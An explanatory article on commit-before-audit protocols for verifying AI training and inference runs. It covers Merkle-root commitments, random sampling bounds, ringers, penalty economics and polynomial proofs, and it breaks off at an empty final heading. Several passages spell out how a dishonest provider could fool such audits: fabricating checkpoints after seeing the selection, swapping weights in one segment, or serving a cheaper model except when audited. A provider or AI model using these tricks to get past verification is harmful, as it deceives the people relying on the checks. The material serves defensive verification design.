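# Commit-before-audit protocols for verifying AI computation, and why the prover must commit before the audit is selected

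## What is a commit-before-audit protocol?

A commit-before-audit protocol is a procedure for checking a long computation without repeating all of it. The party that ran the computation first publishes a short value that fixes its complete record of the work. The other party waits for this value before picking a few parts of the record at random and recomputing them. The method developed in the 1990s and 2000s, partly in the theory of cryptographic proofs and partly in projects that sent scientific computations to strangers' machines over the internet. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, where repeating a single training run can cost more than any outside checker could spend.

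### The problem

A company might pay a cloud provider to train a model, and the provider could do half of the work, fabricate the rest and charge the full price. Or a developer might have to tell a regulator what its chips computed last month, and want to declare a different computation from the one it ran. In both cases one party, the prover, claims to have run a particular computation. The other party, the verifier, wants evidence for the claim but can redo only a small part of the computation.

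In *Distributed Execution with Remote Audit*, Monrose, Wyckoff and Rubin (1999) distinguished two motives for lying about a computation. A "cheating" worker wants to save effort, while a "malicious" one wants a wrong result to be accepted, even if that takes more work than honesty would. Their system addressed only cheating workers. Both motives matter for AI. In *SciCheck*, a system for checking training runs between scientists, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) assume that some opponents skip the training and others train in full, but on data they were not supposed to use.

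One remedy is to give the same task to several machines and compare the results. SETI@home, which searched radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence on volunteers' computers, did this on a large scale. *Sabotage-tolerance and trust management in desktop grid computing* (Domingues, Sousa and Silva, 2007) points out that this at least doubles the computation required. It also fails if colluding volunteers control most of the copies. Einstein@home, another volunteer project, went from three copies of each task to two when its computations became heavier. Planting a few test tasks with known answers takes less computation, but a worker who can tell the tests from the real tasks can do only the tests properly. According to the same paper, early versions of SETI@home had this problem.

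Recomputing a random sample of the real work avoids both problems, provided that the verifier can redo the work one piece at a time. Training meets this condition because it adjusts a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) through a long series of small updates, each computed from a batch of data. A run could be cut into 10,000 segments of a hundred updates each, for example. Each segment is one step, a unit of work that the verifier can recompute from its recorded starting state without redoing the others. For each step, the prover keeps the records that Nguyen and colleagues have their scientists keep: a checkpoint at the start (the weights, the internal state of the optimizer that computes the updates, and the state of any random changes made to the data), a list of the batches used, and the weights at the end. The records of all 10,000 segments make up the trace.

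Dividing the run into short segments also avoids a problem specific to training. Two honest runs of the same procedure from different random starting weights end at different weights, both valid, so a verifier who trained a second model would learn little by comparing the two. But Nguyen and colleagues note that a few updates from the same starting state, using the same batches, produce the same result except for small differences in how computers round numbers.

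The trace is far too big to send. For a model with a billion four-byte weights and an optimizer such as Adam, which keeps two more numbers of the same size for every weight, one checkpoint takes 12 gigabytes and 10,000 take 120 terabytes. The prover can instead keep the trace and send only the segments the verifier requests, but it has to fix the contents of the whole trace before it sees the requests. Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, considered the same arrangement without this step, for long mathematical proofs whose correctness a verifier can test by reading a few random bits. If the prover only answers questions about the proof and never hands it over, a dishonest prover can succeed every time, because it can make up each answer to suit the question.

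### Fixing a long record with one short value

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length string called its hash. SHA-256, a common one, returns 32 bytes whether the input is a single word or a 12-gigabyte checkpoint. The same input always gives the same hash, and the slightest change gives an unrelated one. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, so anyone who hands over a hash is, for practical purposes, committed to the data behind it.

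The prover could hash the entire trace at once, but then the verifier would need the entire trace to check any part of it. The prover could instead hash each segment separately and send the list of hashes. For 10,000 segments, the list would be only 320 kilobytes, but it grows in proportion to the number of items hashed, and some computations have billions. A Merkle tree reduces the list to a single hash and still lets the verifier check one item at a time.

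Take a run of only eight segments. The prover hashes the record of each, which gives eight leaves, h1 to h8. It then joins neighboring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so that h12 is the hash of h1 followed by h2. It does the same with the four results, and again with the two that remain:

```
                      R
              /               \
          h1234               h5678
         /     \             /     \
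       h12     h34         h56     h78
      /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
     h1  h2  h3  h4      h5  h6  h7  h8
```

The hash at the top, R, is the Merkle root. It is 32 bytes long but depends on every byte of all eight records. The prover commits to the whole trace by sending R to the verifier.

Later the verifier may want to see segment 3. The prover sends the record of that segment and three sibling hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. Writing H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two strings, the verifier computes

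```
h3    = H(record of segment 3)
h34   = H(h3 ‖ h4)
h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)
R'    = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)
```

and compares R' with the root it received at the start. If they agree, this is the record to which the prover committed. To pass off a different record, the prover would have to find sibling hashes that still lead to R, and so two different inputs with the same hash. Nor can it present the record of segment 5 as that of segment 3, since a segment's position determines on which side each sibling goes.

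*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) defines a cryptographic opening as a short proof that reveals the value at one position and convinces a verifier that it is the committed value, without revealing the other entries.

Each level of the tree adds one sibling hash, so an opening requires about log2 N hashes for N leaves. An opening takes three hashes for eight leaves and at most 14, or 448 bytes, for ten thousand. Doubling the length of the run adds one more hash. This count applies to any kind of trace. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) treats a computation as a table with T rows for successive moments and S columns for memory cells. Checking a single entry against the root takes time proportional to log T + log S.

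This reduces the data needed to prove that a record is genuine, but the prover must still send the record itself. In the billion-weight example, each opened segment includes a 12-gigabyte starting checkpoint and 4 gigabytes of final weights, so an audit of 100 segments transfers 1.6 terabytes of model data and about 45 kilobytes of hashes.

### The moves in order

For the run of 10,000 segments, with 100 audited, the protocol goes like this:

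1. The prover and the verifier agree on the program and its inputs.
2. The prover runs the computation and records the trace.
3. The prover builds a Merkle tree over the 10,000 records and sends the root.
4. The prover learns the audit selection, a random choice of 100 segments, which nobody could have known before the root arrived.
5. The prover opens those 100 records.
6. The verifier checks each opening against the root, loads the starting checkpoint, recomputes the segment and compares the outcome with the committed final weights.
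7. The verifier accepts the run if every audited segment matches, and rejects it otherwise.

The verifier has recomputed one percent of the run. That one percent is informative about the other 99 percent because the third move comes before the fourth, as the next section proves.

The parties need to specify the program carefully, because if they leave something open, an honest segment may fail to reproduce, or a dishonest prover may blame a mismatch on it. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking paid training, has the model's owner publish the starting model, the dataset and the training rule, including the optimizer, the batch size and when to stop. The owner also publishes the random seeds, the order of the data, the schedule of learning rates (how large the updates are at each point) and the numerical precision. Both sides can then work out, before training begins, which batch belongs to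 which update, and the prover has no random choices left to make. Nguyen and colleagues fix somewhat less in advance. Their scientist posts a full specification of the run to a tamper-evident public ledger, but the batches used go into the committed record of each segment.

The verifier can make the comparison in the sixth move in two ways. Monrose and colleagues had the verifier hash its own result and compare that with the hash the worker had committed. The worker never has to send the final state, but the method works only if recomputation reproduces every bit, because one rounding difference changes the hash completely. Training on graphics chips often isn't reproducible to the bit, so Nguyen and colleagues have the verifier obtain the committed final weights and measure how far its own result is from them, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. The results match if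 this relative distance is within a set tolerance.

A verifier also has to check that each segment starts with the final weights of the one before it. Otherwise, a prover could commit to 10,000 correctly computed segments that start from unrelated states, and each would pass on its own. The verifier can test whether the weights match by opening a neighboring record as well. Monrose and colleagues avoided the problem by recording each boundary state only once, so that the end of one segment is the start of the next by construction.

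Dividing the computation into shorter steps makes each step faster to recompute, but the prover has to save more states. Monrose and colleagues measured this on a brute-force search that took 277 seconds on one machine. When the worker saved its state after every tenth of the job, the search took 458 seconds. When it saved its state at every step, the search took 1,452 seconds, more than five times the original. Checking a randomly chosen 10 percent of one worker's states took the verifier 109 seconds, well above a tenth of the original time, because the verifier also had to load and compare states. These measurements used a Java debugger on 1990s hardware, so they don't show what the overhead would be today, but anyone who designs such an audit for AI faces the same tradeoff.

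They also assumed that it is hard to reach the correct final state of a step without doing the step. Their example of a step that fails this condition is one that produces a single bit, since a worker who skips it can guess the bit half the time. A step that produces a billion weights meets the condition because nobody will guess them all correctly.

Commit-before-audit protocols also apply to inference. In *PrivaDE* (2025), a system for data marketplaces, the prover runs a trained model on a batch of N inputs. It commits to the model's parameters and the inputs in separate Merkle roots, runs the model on every input, and commits to the intermediate results of every layer. The verifier then draws a random sample of inputs. The prover answers with zero-knowledge proofs that the computation was correct, which the verifier can check without seeing the model or redoing the computation.

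### Where the method came from

Joe Kilian introduced the commit-first order to cryptography by having a prover hash a long proof into a Merkle tree before the verifier asked for any of its bits. Micali credits this construction as the most relevant to his own. Monrose and colleagues applied the same order to ordinary programs. Their worker sent a separate hash for each saved state, and the verifier then picked one of the states at random and ran the program from there to the next saved state.

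*Uncheatable Grid Computing* (Du, Jia, Mangal and Murugesan, 2004) describes commitment-based sampling, the version that most resembles today's protocols. The scheme was meant for paid successors to projects like SETI@home, in which a supervisor gives a participant a function and a large set of inputs to evaluate it on. Volunteers had already tried to inflate their credit, and money would give people a stronger reason to cheat. The participant evaluates the function on every input, builds a Merkle tree over the results and sends the root to the supervisor, who replies with a random sample of inputs. For each sampled input, the participant returns the result and its sibling hashes, and the supervisor recomputes the result and the path to the root. The paper also describes a variant that needs no reply from the supervisor, which raises problems about who controls the sample.

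In their 2005 poster *Uncheatable Grid Computing and Its Application in Drug Discovery*, Murugesan and Du built the scheme into two programs for molecular docking, which searches for ways a candidate drug might fit a protein. This work is easy to cheat on. In the poster's example, a supervisor pays $200 for scoring 100 million configurations and asks for only the best 100. A participant who stopped halfway could still return 100 plausible configurations.

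For a docking job with 10^10 scores and a sample of 1,000, the participant sends 0.53 megabytes. The alternative in the poster, sampling without a commitment, requires sending every score, which at two bytes each comes to 20 gigabytes. The supervisor recomputes one score in ten million. The 0.53 megabytes agrees with the formula for openings, because log2 of 10^10 is about 33, and 33 hashes of 16 bytes (a usual length then) for each of 1,000 samples come to roughly half a megabyte.

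The other program is closer to training because each calculation depends on those before it. It moves one molecule at random, calculates the energy, and keeps or discards the move depending on the result. With about 10^8 energy calculations and again 1,000 samples, a modified version of the scheme sent 4 megabytes, while sampling without a commitment would have sent 4.8 gigabytes. The reduction was about 1,200-fold, compared with 38,000-fold for the independent scores.

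Domingues and colleagues objected that every participant has to build and store a possibly huge tree, and that rebuilding it burdens the supervisor. The first objection was fair, because a complete tree over 10^10 results contains about 2 × 10^10 hashes, or 320 gigabytes at 16 bytes each, which was a lot for a home computer in 2005. The second seems overstated, since the supervisor rebuilds only one path per sample. In a training run, the checkpoints take up far more space than the tree, which is well under a megabyte for 10,000 segments. Nguyen and colleagues therefore have the prover commit once per epoch (one pass through the training data), learn which of that epoch's segments the verifier will check, and delete the checkpoints for the rest.

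## Why must the prover commit before the audit is selected?

Suppose the third and fourth moves are swapped, so the verifier announces its selection before the prover sends the root. The verifier wants to recompute 29 of the 10,000 segments. Nguyen and colleagues calculated that a sample this size catches at least 95 percent of runs in which the prover fabricated a tenth of the segments. The verifier draws 29 segment numbers, including 4,127, sends them to the prover and waits for the root.

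A dishonest prover now needs only 29 valid records. For segment 4,127, it makes up a starting checkpoint, perhaps by adding noise to the initial weights, runs the hundred updates from there on the agreed batches, and saves the result. It does the same for the other 28 segments and fills the remaining 9,971 places with random bytes. Then it builds the Merkle tree and sends the root. Every opening leads to the root because the opened records are in the tree, and every recomputation matches because the prover did run those updates. The prover passes with certainty after doing 0.29 percent of the work. A bigger sample would mean more work for the prover but would not make the fraud more likely to fail. If the verifier announced 1,000 segments, the prover would do a tenth of the work and still pass every time.

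### Why the chain of steps doesn't help

A dishonest prover can skip the 4,126 segments that an honest one must compute before segment 4,127, if it is free to choose that segment's starting state after hearing the selection. When the verifier recomputes the segment, it checks only that a hundred updates lead from the starting state to the ending state. This doesn't show where the starting state came from, so the prover could have made it up.

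Even if the verifier also opens segment 4,126 to check that it ends where 4,127 starts, the prover can pass the check by copying the invented weights into both records. The record of 4,126 is then false, because no training led to those weights, but the verifier won't notice unless it recomputes 4,126 too, and the prover knows that it won't. If both segments are selected, the prover computes one after the other, which takes no extra computation.

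Only the two ends of the run constrain the prover. Segment 1 must start from the agreed initial weights, so the prover uses those weights if the verifier selects that segment. Segment 10,000 must end with the model the prover delivers, so the prover can deliver whatever that segment produces. If it wants the model to seem properly trained, it can start the last segment from the result of a training run that used much less compute.

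For the same reason, making the prover hand over the final model before the selection isn't enough. A run of 10,000 segments passes through 10,001 states, and the final model fixes only one of them. A prover who has kept a valid record of the last segment can still invent the other audited segments when the request arrives, so the fraud takes at most 30 segments of work instead of 29.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) identifies this weakness in SVIP, a scheme for detecting when a provider advertises a large language model but answers users with a cheaper one. After the provider answers, SVIP's verifier asks for a value computed from the model's internal activations. A dishonest provider can run the advertised model only for these requests and keep serving everyone else with the cheaper one. In Liu's protocol, the provider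 commits, with each answer, to a summary of the activations at every position in the text, and the verifier then picks which positions to open. In tests on three models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, this protocol rejected all 17 simulated cheaters, all of which passed an SVIP-style check.

A provider can still evade detection under Liu's protocol by running the advertised model in the background to produce the commitments, but it has to do so for every answer because it doesn't know which ones the verifier will check. On Liu's hardware, this took 97 percent as long as honest service, so the provider gains little by cheating. Liu tested only one setup and doesn't claim that the figure holds in general.

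### The bound when the trace comes first

Committing first is easiest to analyze if the prover sends the verifier the whole trace (120 terabytes in the billion-weight example) before the verifier draws any numbers. Then no hash is needed, and there is no doubt about what the trace contains.

A segment is false if it would fail the verifier's checks, and true otherwise. Once the verifier holds the trace, the prover cannot change which of the N segments are false. Let F be the number of false segments, so that s = F/N. The verifier draws k different segments, and every set of k is equally likely, whatever the trace contains. The prover passes only if all k are true.

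The first draw lands on a true segment with probability (N − F)/N, which is 1 − s. If it does, N − 1 segments remain, of which N − F − 1 are true, so the second draw lands on a true one with probability (N − F − 1)/(N − 1). This is no higher than before, because taking one from both the top and the bottom of a fraction below 1 makes it smaller. The same goes for each later draw, so

```
Pr[pass] = (N−F)/N × (N−F−1)/(N−1) × ... × (N−F−k+1)/(N−k+1)

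         ≤ (1 − s)^k
```

With 1,000 false segments out of 10,000 and k = 29, the exact probability of passing is 4.69 percent, and the bound gives 4.71 percent. The prover can still choose which segments to fake, but the choice doesn't help, because the verifier is equally likely to pick any set of 29. The prover that computed only 29 segments was certain to pass when it knew the selection. Now it passes only if the verifier draws exactly those 29, which has a probability of about one in 10^85.

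Because "false" means failing the check, the bound doesn't cover fakery that the check tolerates. In an experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a simulated forger stopped training after 35 of a segment's 50 updates. The verifier drew that segment and accepted it, because the error of 0.58 was below a loose tolerance of 0.65. The bound also covers only the trace, not the model that the prover delivers. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a prover could commit to one run and submit the model from another, unless the verifier also checks that the last segment ends with the submitted model.

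If the verifier's check of the selected steps is fallible, the soundness error also has to account for the probability that the check accepts a false step. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) analyzes this case for language-model inference. The prover divides the computation into chunks, commits to the values at every boundary between them, and then supplies a cryptographic proof for each sampled chunk, so the verifier doesn't have to recompute it. A dishonest prover passes if the sample misses every false chunk or if the proof system accepts a false one, so the soundness error is at most the sum of the two probabilities. Better proofs reduce only the probability that the proof system accepts a false chunk.

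Lim and Yong also show that the chain of steps helps the verifier only if the prover commits to the trace before the audit is selected. If the prover then invents one boundary state in an otherwise honest computation, both the chunk that ends at that state and the chunk that starts there are false. To have only one false chunk, the prover must recompute everything that follows from the invented state.

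### Replacing the trace with a hash

In practice the prover sends a 32-byte root in place of the 120 terabytes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* sets out this substitution as a general theorem. It starts from an idealized test, in which the verifier can look up any entry of a trace that the prover can no longer change, and then replaces the lookups with openings of a commitment. If a cheating prover passes the idealized test with probability at most ε, it passes the real one with probability at most ε plus a negligible amount, meaning one too small to matter for any prover with feasible computing power. For a random audit this gives

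```
soundness error ≤ (1 − s)^k + Pr[the prover breaks binding]
```

The second term can't be zero, because a hash is much shorter than the data it represents. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs, while a single 12-gigabyte checkpoint can take about 2^(96 billion) different values, so an enormous number of traces share any given root. A prover with unlimited computing power could send a root, wait for the selection, and then search for another trace with the same root in which the 29 selected segments are true. It would then pass every time, as in the first order. This attack works only if the verifier receives just the root instead of the whole trace.

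A real prover is very unlikely to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, a prover who computed 2^80 hashes would find such a pair with probability about 2^-97, or one in 10^29. In most audits, that is far smaller than the probability that the random sample misses cheating.

The derivation of (1 − s)^k assumed a trace that was either true or false at each segment, but if many traces share a root, it isn't obvious which of them is "the committed trace". Cryptographers answer this by looking at what the prover can open. In a thought experiment, they treat the prover as a computer program, run it until it has sent the root, and save a copy of its entire memory. They give it a selection and write down the records it opens, then restore the saved memory and repeat with a different selection, until every segment the prover is willing to open has come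 up. No verifier can do this to a real prover, but the thought experiment shows what the prover must have had when it sent the root.

Now suppose that the prover opens segment 4,127 with one record in one of these runs and with a different record in another, and that both openings check out. Whoever ran the procedure would then have found two inputs with the same hash, which nobody can feasibly do. Barring that, the procedure gives at most one record for each segment, and together these records are the committed trace. A segment that the prover never opens counts as false, since any selection that includes it ends in rejection. The saved memory determines all of this before any selection exists, so the counting argument applies just as if the prover had sent 120 terabytes. (The procedure has to be feasible as well, so full proofs limit the number of repetitions and accept a small loss for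 segments that the prover opens only rarely.)

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of reasoning in a protocol for checking AI providers' bills. The provider commits to the record of each model call in a signed receipt, and an auditor later picks finalized bills at random. The paper's proof extracts the record behind each commitment, and if it extracted two different records, the provider would have broken binding. Committing early also saves time, because the provider can't change the record afterward and so doesn't have to prove that it metered a call correctly unless an auditor asks. In a test with eight calls, deferring the proofs cut the protocol's immediate delay from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. Producing evidence on demand broke SVIP, but it is safe here because the provider has already committed to the record that the evidence must be about.

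### What the order has to achieve

The derivation assumed that every set of 29 segments is equally likely to be selected, whatever trace the prover has committed to. This requires that the prover not know the selection when it fixes the trace, and that the selection be independent of that trace. A prover who knows the selection can fit the trace to it, which violates the assumption. Using a formula to compute the selection from the root can also violate it. The prover can't predict the formula's result for any particular trace, but it can try different traces until it gets a selection it likes.

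This condition doesn't require drawing the selection after the commitment, but doing so is the most convenient way to meet it, and most protocols do. *VeriLLM* (2025), a framework for checking inference by a network of untrusted machines, derives the audited positions only after all the commitments are public. It uses a verifiable random function, which produces unpredictable numbers along with a proof that its operator computed them correctly.

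Selecting the audit after the prover commits can still fail. If the verifier waits for the root and then draws its numbers from a generator seeded with the day's date, the prover can run the same generator before committing. Lim and Yong describe a subtler failure, in which the prover registers many commitments, waits for the random value that determines the sample, and then declares which commitment was the real one. Every commitment predates the selection, but the prover chooses among them after seeing it. Lim and Yong therefore require an independent service to record exactly one commitment for each request before the random value exists.

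The verifier can also select the audit early, as long as it keeps the selection secret until the prover has committed. It could draw its 29 numbers before the training run begins and reveal them only after the root arrives. The trace can't depend on numbers that the prover has never seen, so the bound is the same. If the prover worries that the verifier might switch the numbers, the verifier can commit to them at the start, using a commitment that is hiding as well as binding. In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues drew their segments at the start of each run. They note that this made no difference for their simulated forgers, who ignored the draws, but that it would matter with a scientist who could see them.

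*IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing commercial language models, depends on the auditor secretly choosing which answers to check before the provider computes them. The auditor's queries look like any other user's. With every answer, the provider returns a commitment to the model's logits, the scores it uses to pick each word or piece of a word. Once the auditor has both the answer and the commitment, it reveals who it is and asks for a proof. If it revealed itself after the answer but before the commitment, the provider could make up its evidence on demand, as with SVIP.

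### Hiding the selection in plain sight

The prover can even hold information about the selection, as long as it can't use that information. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) uses this idea in a scheme for projects that pay strangers to search a large set of inputs, for example to find the password that produces a given hash. Before handing out the work, the supervisor secretly picks a few inputs from the participant's share, computes the function on them, and adds the results to the list of targets. The participant has to report every input that produces a value on the list, and can't tell the planted values, known as ringers, from the other targets.

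The function has to be hard to invert, so that the participant can find the input behind a ringer only by evaluating the function there. If there are 29 ringers, a participant who skips a tenth of its share therefore has a chance of about 0.9^29, or 4.7 percent, of finding them all, as in the audit of the training run. Although the supervisor selects the inputs first and sends the participant values computed from them, the participant's choice of which inputs to skip is still independent of that selection.

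The scheme needs no commitment to a trace because the supervisor never asks a follow-up question. The participant sends all the inputs it found in a single report, so it has no later chance to invent anything.

In the ringer scheme, a participant who knows how many ringers there are can stop after finding the last one, because nobody will check the rest of its work. Golle and Mironov address this by adding fake ringers, values that no input in the participant's share produces, so that the participant can't tell whether it has found them all. They offer a weaker version, which only makes cheating unprofitable, and stronger ones that let participants prove with high probability that they did most of the work.

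Ringers work poorly for training because the verifier has to know the correct results before the work starts. The correct final weights of segment 4,127 depend on all the segments before it, so the verifier would have to do 41 percent of the training itself before planting one there. When the prover commits to a trace, it supplies the starting checkpoint of every segment, so the verifier can begin at any segment it selects.

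## How much cheating does a random audit catch, and can it catch a single false step?

If a fraction s of the committed steps is false, a random audit of k steps misses all of them with probability at most (1 − s)^k, as the previous section derived. A verifier that accepts a probability δ of missing the fraud can solve this for the number of steps it has to recompute:

```
k ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − s)
```

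To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false step when 10 percent of the steps are false, the verifier sets δ to 0.05 and s to 0.1. The formula gives 2.996 / 0.1054 = 28.4, which rounds up to the 29 steps of the earlier example. When s is small, ln(1 − s) is close to −s, so the verifier needs to audit about 3/s steps for 95 percent and 4.6/s for 99 percent.

| Share of steps that are false | k for 95% | k for 99% | k for 99.9999% |
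|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7 | 20 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 132 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1,375 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 13,809 |

An auditor can cut the chance of missing fraud from one in 20 to one in a million by checking less than five times as many steps, but catching fraud that is a tenth as common, with the same confidence, takes ten times as many. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose hashing all the data that enters or leaves a data center, so that an inspector can later demand any of it. They calculate that 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of revealing misreporting of 0.1 percent of the records.

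Some protocols need far more confidence than 95 percent. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a design for checking answers from commercial language models, lets the prover derive the audit selection from its own commitment, so a dishonest prover can discard a selection that would expose it and try again. Song allows for 2^64 tries and wants the total probability of success to stay below 2^-40, about one in a trillion, so each try must succeed with probability below 2^-104. If half of the work is false, 105 samples are enough, since 0.5^105 = 2^-105. Song takes 105 samples from each of three separate pools, for a total of 315. Lowering the fraction of false work that the audit must catch from half to a tenth raises the total to 2,073 and multiplies the proof's overhead by about 6.6. Song's security claim doesn't cover fractions below the chosen threshold.

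### Why the length of the run hardly matters

N doesn't appear in the formula for k, which may seem odd, since 29 segments are 29 percent of a run of 100 and almost nothing in a run of a million. The exact probability for a sample without repeats does depend on N. If F of the N steps are false, the prover passes when all k audited steps come from the N − F true ones, so

```
Pr[pass] = C(N − F, k) / C(N, k)
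```

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Written out, this is the product from the previous section. After i true draws, the next one is true with probability 1 − F/(N − i). As long as the verifier has drawn only a small part of the run, N − i is almost N, and every factor is almost 1 − s.

If 10 percent of the steps are false, the exact formula shows that an audit must check 25 steps in a run of 100 to have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false step. It must check 29 in a run of 1,000, 10,000 or a million. Once the sample is a small part of the run, the bound and the exact value are nearly equal.

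The verifier can therefore reduce its computation by asking for shorter steps. The run of 10,000 segments consists of a million updates. If each update were a separate step, a prover who fabricated a tenth of the training would still have a tenth of its steps false, and the verifier would recompute 29 updates instead of 2,900. But the prover would have to keep a checkpoint for each update, which in the billion-weight example means storing 12 petabytes instead of 120 terabytes. The amount of data transferred to the verifier would stay the same, because 29 opened steps come to 464 gigabytes however short they are.

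The required sample size is independent of N only if the fraction of false steps is fixed; if their number is fixed instead, it grows in proportion to N. If a data center exchanges a billion records, for example, falsifying 0.1 percent of them means falsifying a million. The 3,200 challenges of Cankaya and colleagues would probably catch that, but would probably miss a prover who falsifies a thousand.

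### One false step

With F = 1, almost everything in the product cancels:

```
Pr[pass] = (N−1)/N × (N−2)/(N−1) × ... × (N−k)/(N−k+1) = (N − k)/N
```

An audit that samples k of N segments catches a single false step with probability k/N. In the run of 10,000 segments, a sample of 29 catches it 0.29 percent of the time, and a sample of 100 catches it 1 percent of the time. To reach 95 percent, the verifier has to recompute 9,500 segments. Even if ten segments are false (0.1 percent of the run), a 95 percent chance of catching at least one requires a sample of about 2,590, or about a quarter of the training.

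Dividing the run into longer or shorter segments doesn't make a single false step easier to catch. If all steps take the same amount of work, k/N is the share of the run that the verifier recomputes, whether it checks one long segment or a hundred short ones.

A single false step can change the result. Suppose a prover trains honestly through segment 5,999. At the end of segment 6,000, it discards the weights it computed and records others, perhaps from a model it trained elsewhere on forbidden data. It then runs the remaining 4,000 segments honestly from those weights. Every segment except number 6,000 passes recomputation, and every segment starts from the weights recorded at the end of the previous one. If the verifier audits 29 segments at random, the prover passes 99.71 percent of the time. Later training might undo part of the change, but the prover can make the switch as late as it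 likes. If the verifier always recomputes the last segment, the prover can make the switch in the second-to-last.

This fraud saves no work, since the prover still computes 9,999 segments and must also obtain the substitute weights. A prover who wants to avoid a tenth of the work has to falsify about a tenth of the steps, and 29 random samples will usually include at least one of them. A prover who wants a particular wrong result may need to falsify only one step. A random audit is therefore much better at catching what Monrose and colleagues called a cheating worker than at catching a malicious one.

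(For inference, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* has the verifier follow a random path from the output back to the input instead of testing isolated values.)

### Making fraud unprofitable

A low probability of detection may be enough if detection costs the prover a lot. Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced the term covert adversary for an opponent who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to risk exposure. In the simplest model, fraud doesn't pay if

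```
p × L > G
```

where p is the probability that the audit catches the fraud, L is the penalty and G is what the prover gains.

Suppose the run costs $10 million, or $1,000 per segment, and the verifier audits 29 segments. A prover who skips 1,000 segments saves $1 million but is caught with 95.3 percent probability, so any penalty above $1.05 million makes the cheating unprofitable on average. Skipping one segment saves only $1,000, but the audit catches it only 0.29 percent of the time, so the penalty has to exceed $345,000 to make it unprofitable.

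A penalty equal to the price of the run is nearly always enough to deter a prover who only wants to save work. Skipping a fraction s of the work saves s times the price. The audit catches the prover with probability at least 1 − (1 − s)^k, which is more than s whenever k is at least 2 and the prover does some of the work. A prover who skips everything breaks even, so the penalty should be slightly higher than the price.

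The calculation is very different for the prover who switches the weights in segment 6,000. If the substituted model is worth $10 million to it, the penalty needed to deter it must exceed $3.4 billion with 29 audited segments, or $100 million with 1,000. Auditing ten times as many segments allows a penalty a tenth as large, but either the audit or the penalty has to be big. A company can't lose more than it owns, and it will discount a penalty it doesn't expect anyone to enforce.

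*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* recommends its sampling protocol for provers who face penalties and for large deployments, where the probability of detection becomes high over many queries. Suppose a provider falsifies one of 10,000 steps in every answer, and the verifier checks 29 steps of each answer at random. After 1,032 answers, the verifier has a 95 percent chance of having caught the provider, and has recomputed about as many steps as three full answers contain. But the verifier gets only one chance to catch a developer who needs to corrupt just one training run.

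A commenter on a LessWrong post by Naci doubted the claim that covert adversaries are far easier to defend against because random sampling needs to catch only one instance of cheating. The arithmetic supports the claim if the prover has to cheat often, but not if it has to cheat only once.

Large penalties also make false alarms more serious. If one honest segment in 10,000 fails to reproduce because of a hardware quirk, an audit of 29 segments wrongly flags an honest prover 0.29 percent of the time, and an audit of 3,200 segments does so 27 percent of the time. The verifier would have to investigate a failed segment before imposing a penalty, or widen the tolerance and let more fraud through.

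### Spreading one error over the whole record

A random sample misses a single false step because the error appears in only one place. Cryptographers found a way to rewrite the record of a computation so that one error affects most of the new record, and checking a few random positions reveals it. They call the rewritten record a probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP. The long proof that Kilian had the prover hash into a Merkle tree was a PCP.

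The rewriting uses polynomials. Take a toy computation with 10,000 steps, in which the state is a single number and each step squares it and adds 1. All arithmetic is modulo a prime p of about 2.1 billion, so that there are only p possible numbers. The trace consists of 10,001 numbers, x0 to x10000. Exactly one polynomial f of degree at most 10,000 passes through all of them, so that f(0) = x0, f(1) = x1 and so on. The prover computes this polynomial and then forms another one, which measures how far each step is from correct:

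```
E(X) = f(X + 1) − f(X)² − 1
```

If all the steps are correct, E is zero at 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9,999. A polynomial with these zeros is divisible by

```
Z(X) = X (X − 1) (X − 2) ... (X − 9,999)
```

so there is a polynomial Q of degree at most 10,000 for which E(X) = Z(X) × Q(X). The prover commits to the values of f and Q. The verifier then picks a random number r, asks for f(r), f(r + 1) and Q(r), and tests whether the equation holds at r.

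Suppose one step is false. Z is zero at that step but E is not, so the two sides of the equation differ there whatever Q the prover chose. Their difference is therefore a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 20,000, which has at most 20,000 zeros. The verifier misses the false step only if r is one of those zeros, which has a probability of about one in 100,000. Recomputing one random step of the same trace would miss the error 9,999 times in 10,000.

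This works only if the prover commits before it learns r. Otherwise it could make up f(r) and f(r + 1), calculate the Q(r) that satisfies the equation, and pass without doing the computation. Succinct proofs, which are short and quick to check, are therefore also commit-before-audit protocols when they are built on a PCP and a Merkle tree, as Kilian's was. Micali's version removed the verifier's message by computing the positions from the root, but the prover still has to fix the root before it learns the positions.

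The verifier must also check that the committed values come from polynomials of low degree. Otherwise, the prover could set Q to E/Z at every point where Z isn't zero, and almost every r would pass. In a common test, the prover uses a random number from the verifier to combine a polynomial's even-numbered coefficients with its odd-numbered ones, which halves the degree. The prover commits to the result, receives another random number and repeats the step until a constant remains, after about 14 rounds. The verifier then opens random positions in each round to check that the prover combined the coefficients correctly. Practical systems commit to the polynomials at only a few times as many points as there are steps, so they need many queries where the toy example used one.

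*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) applies this method to language models. The prover encodes a model's weights and intermediate values as polynomial values, using a Reed–Solomon code with twice as many entries as the original data. It hashes the code into Merkle trees and only then learns which positions to open. Solberg puts the soundness error at 2^-103, even if only a single number anywhere in the computation is wrong.

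### What full proofs cost

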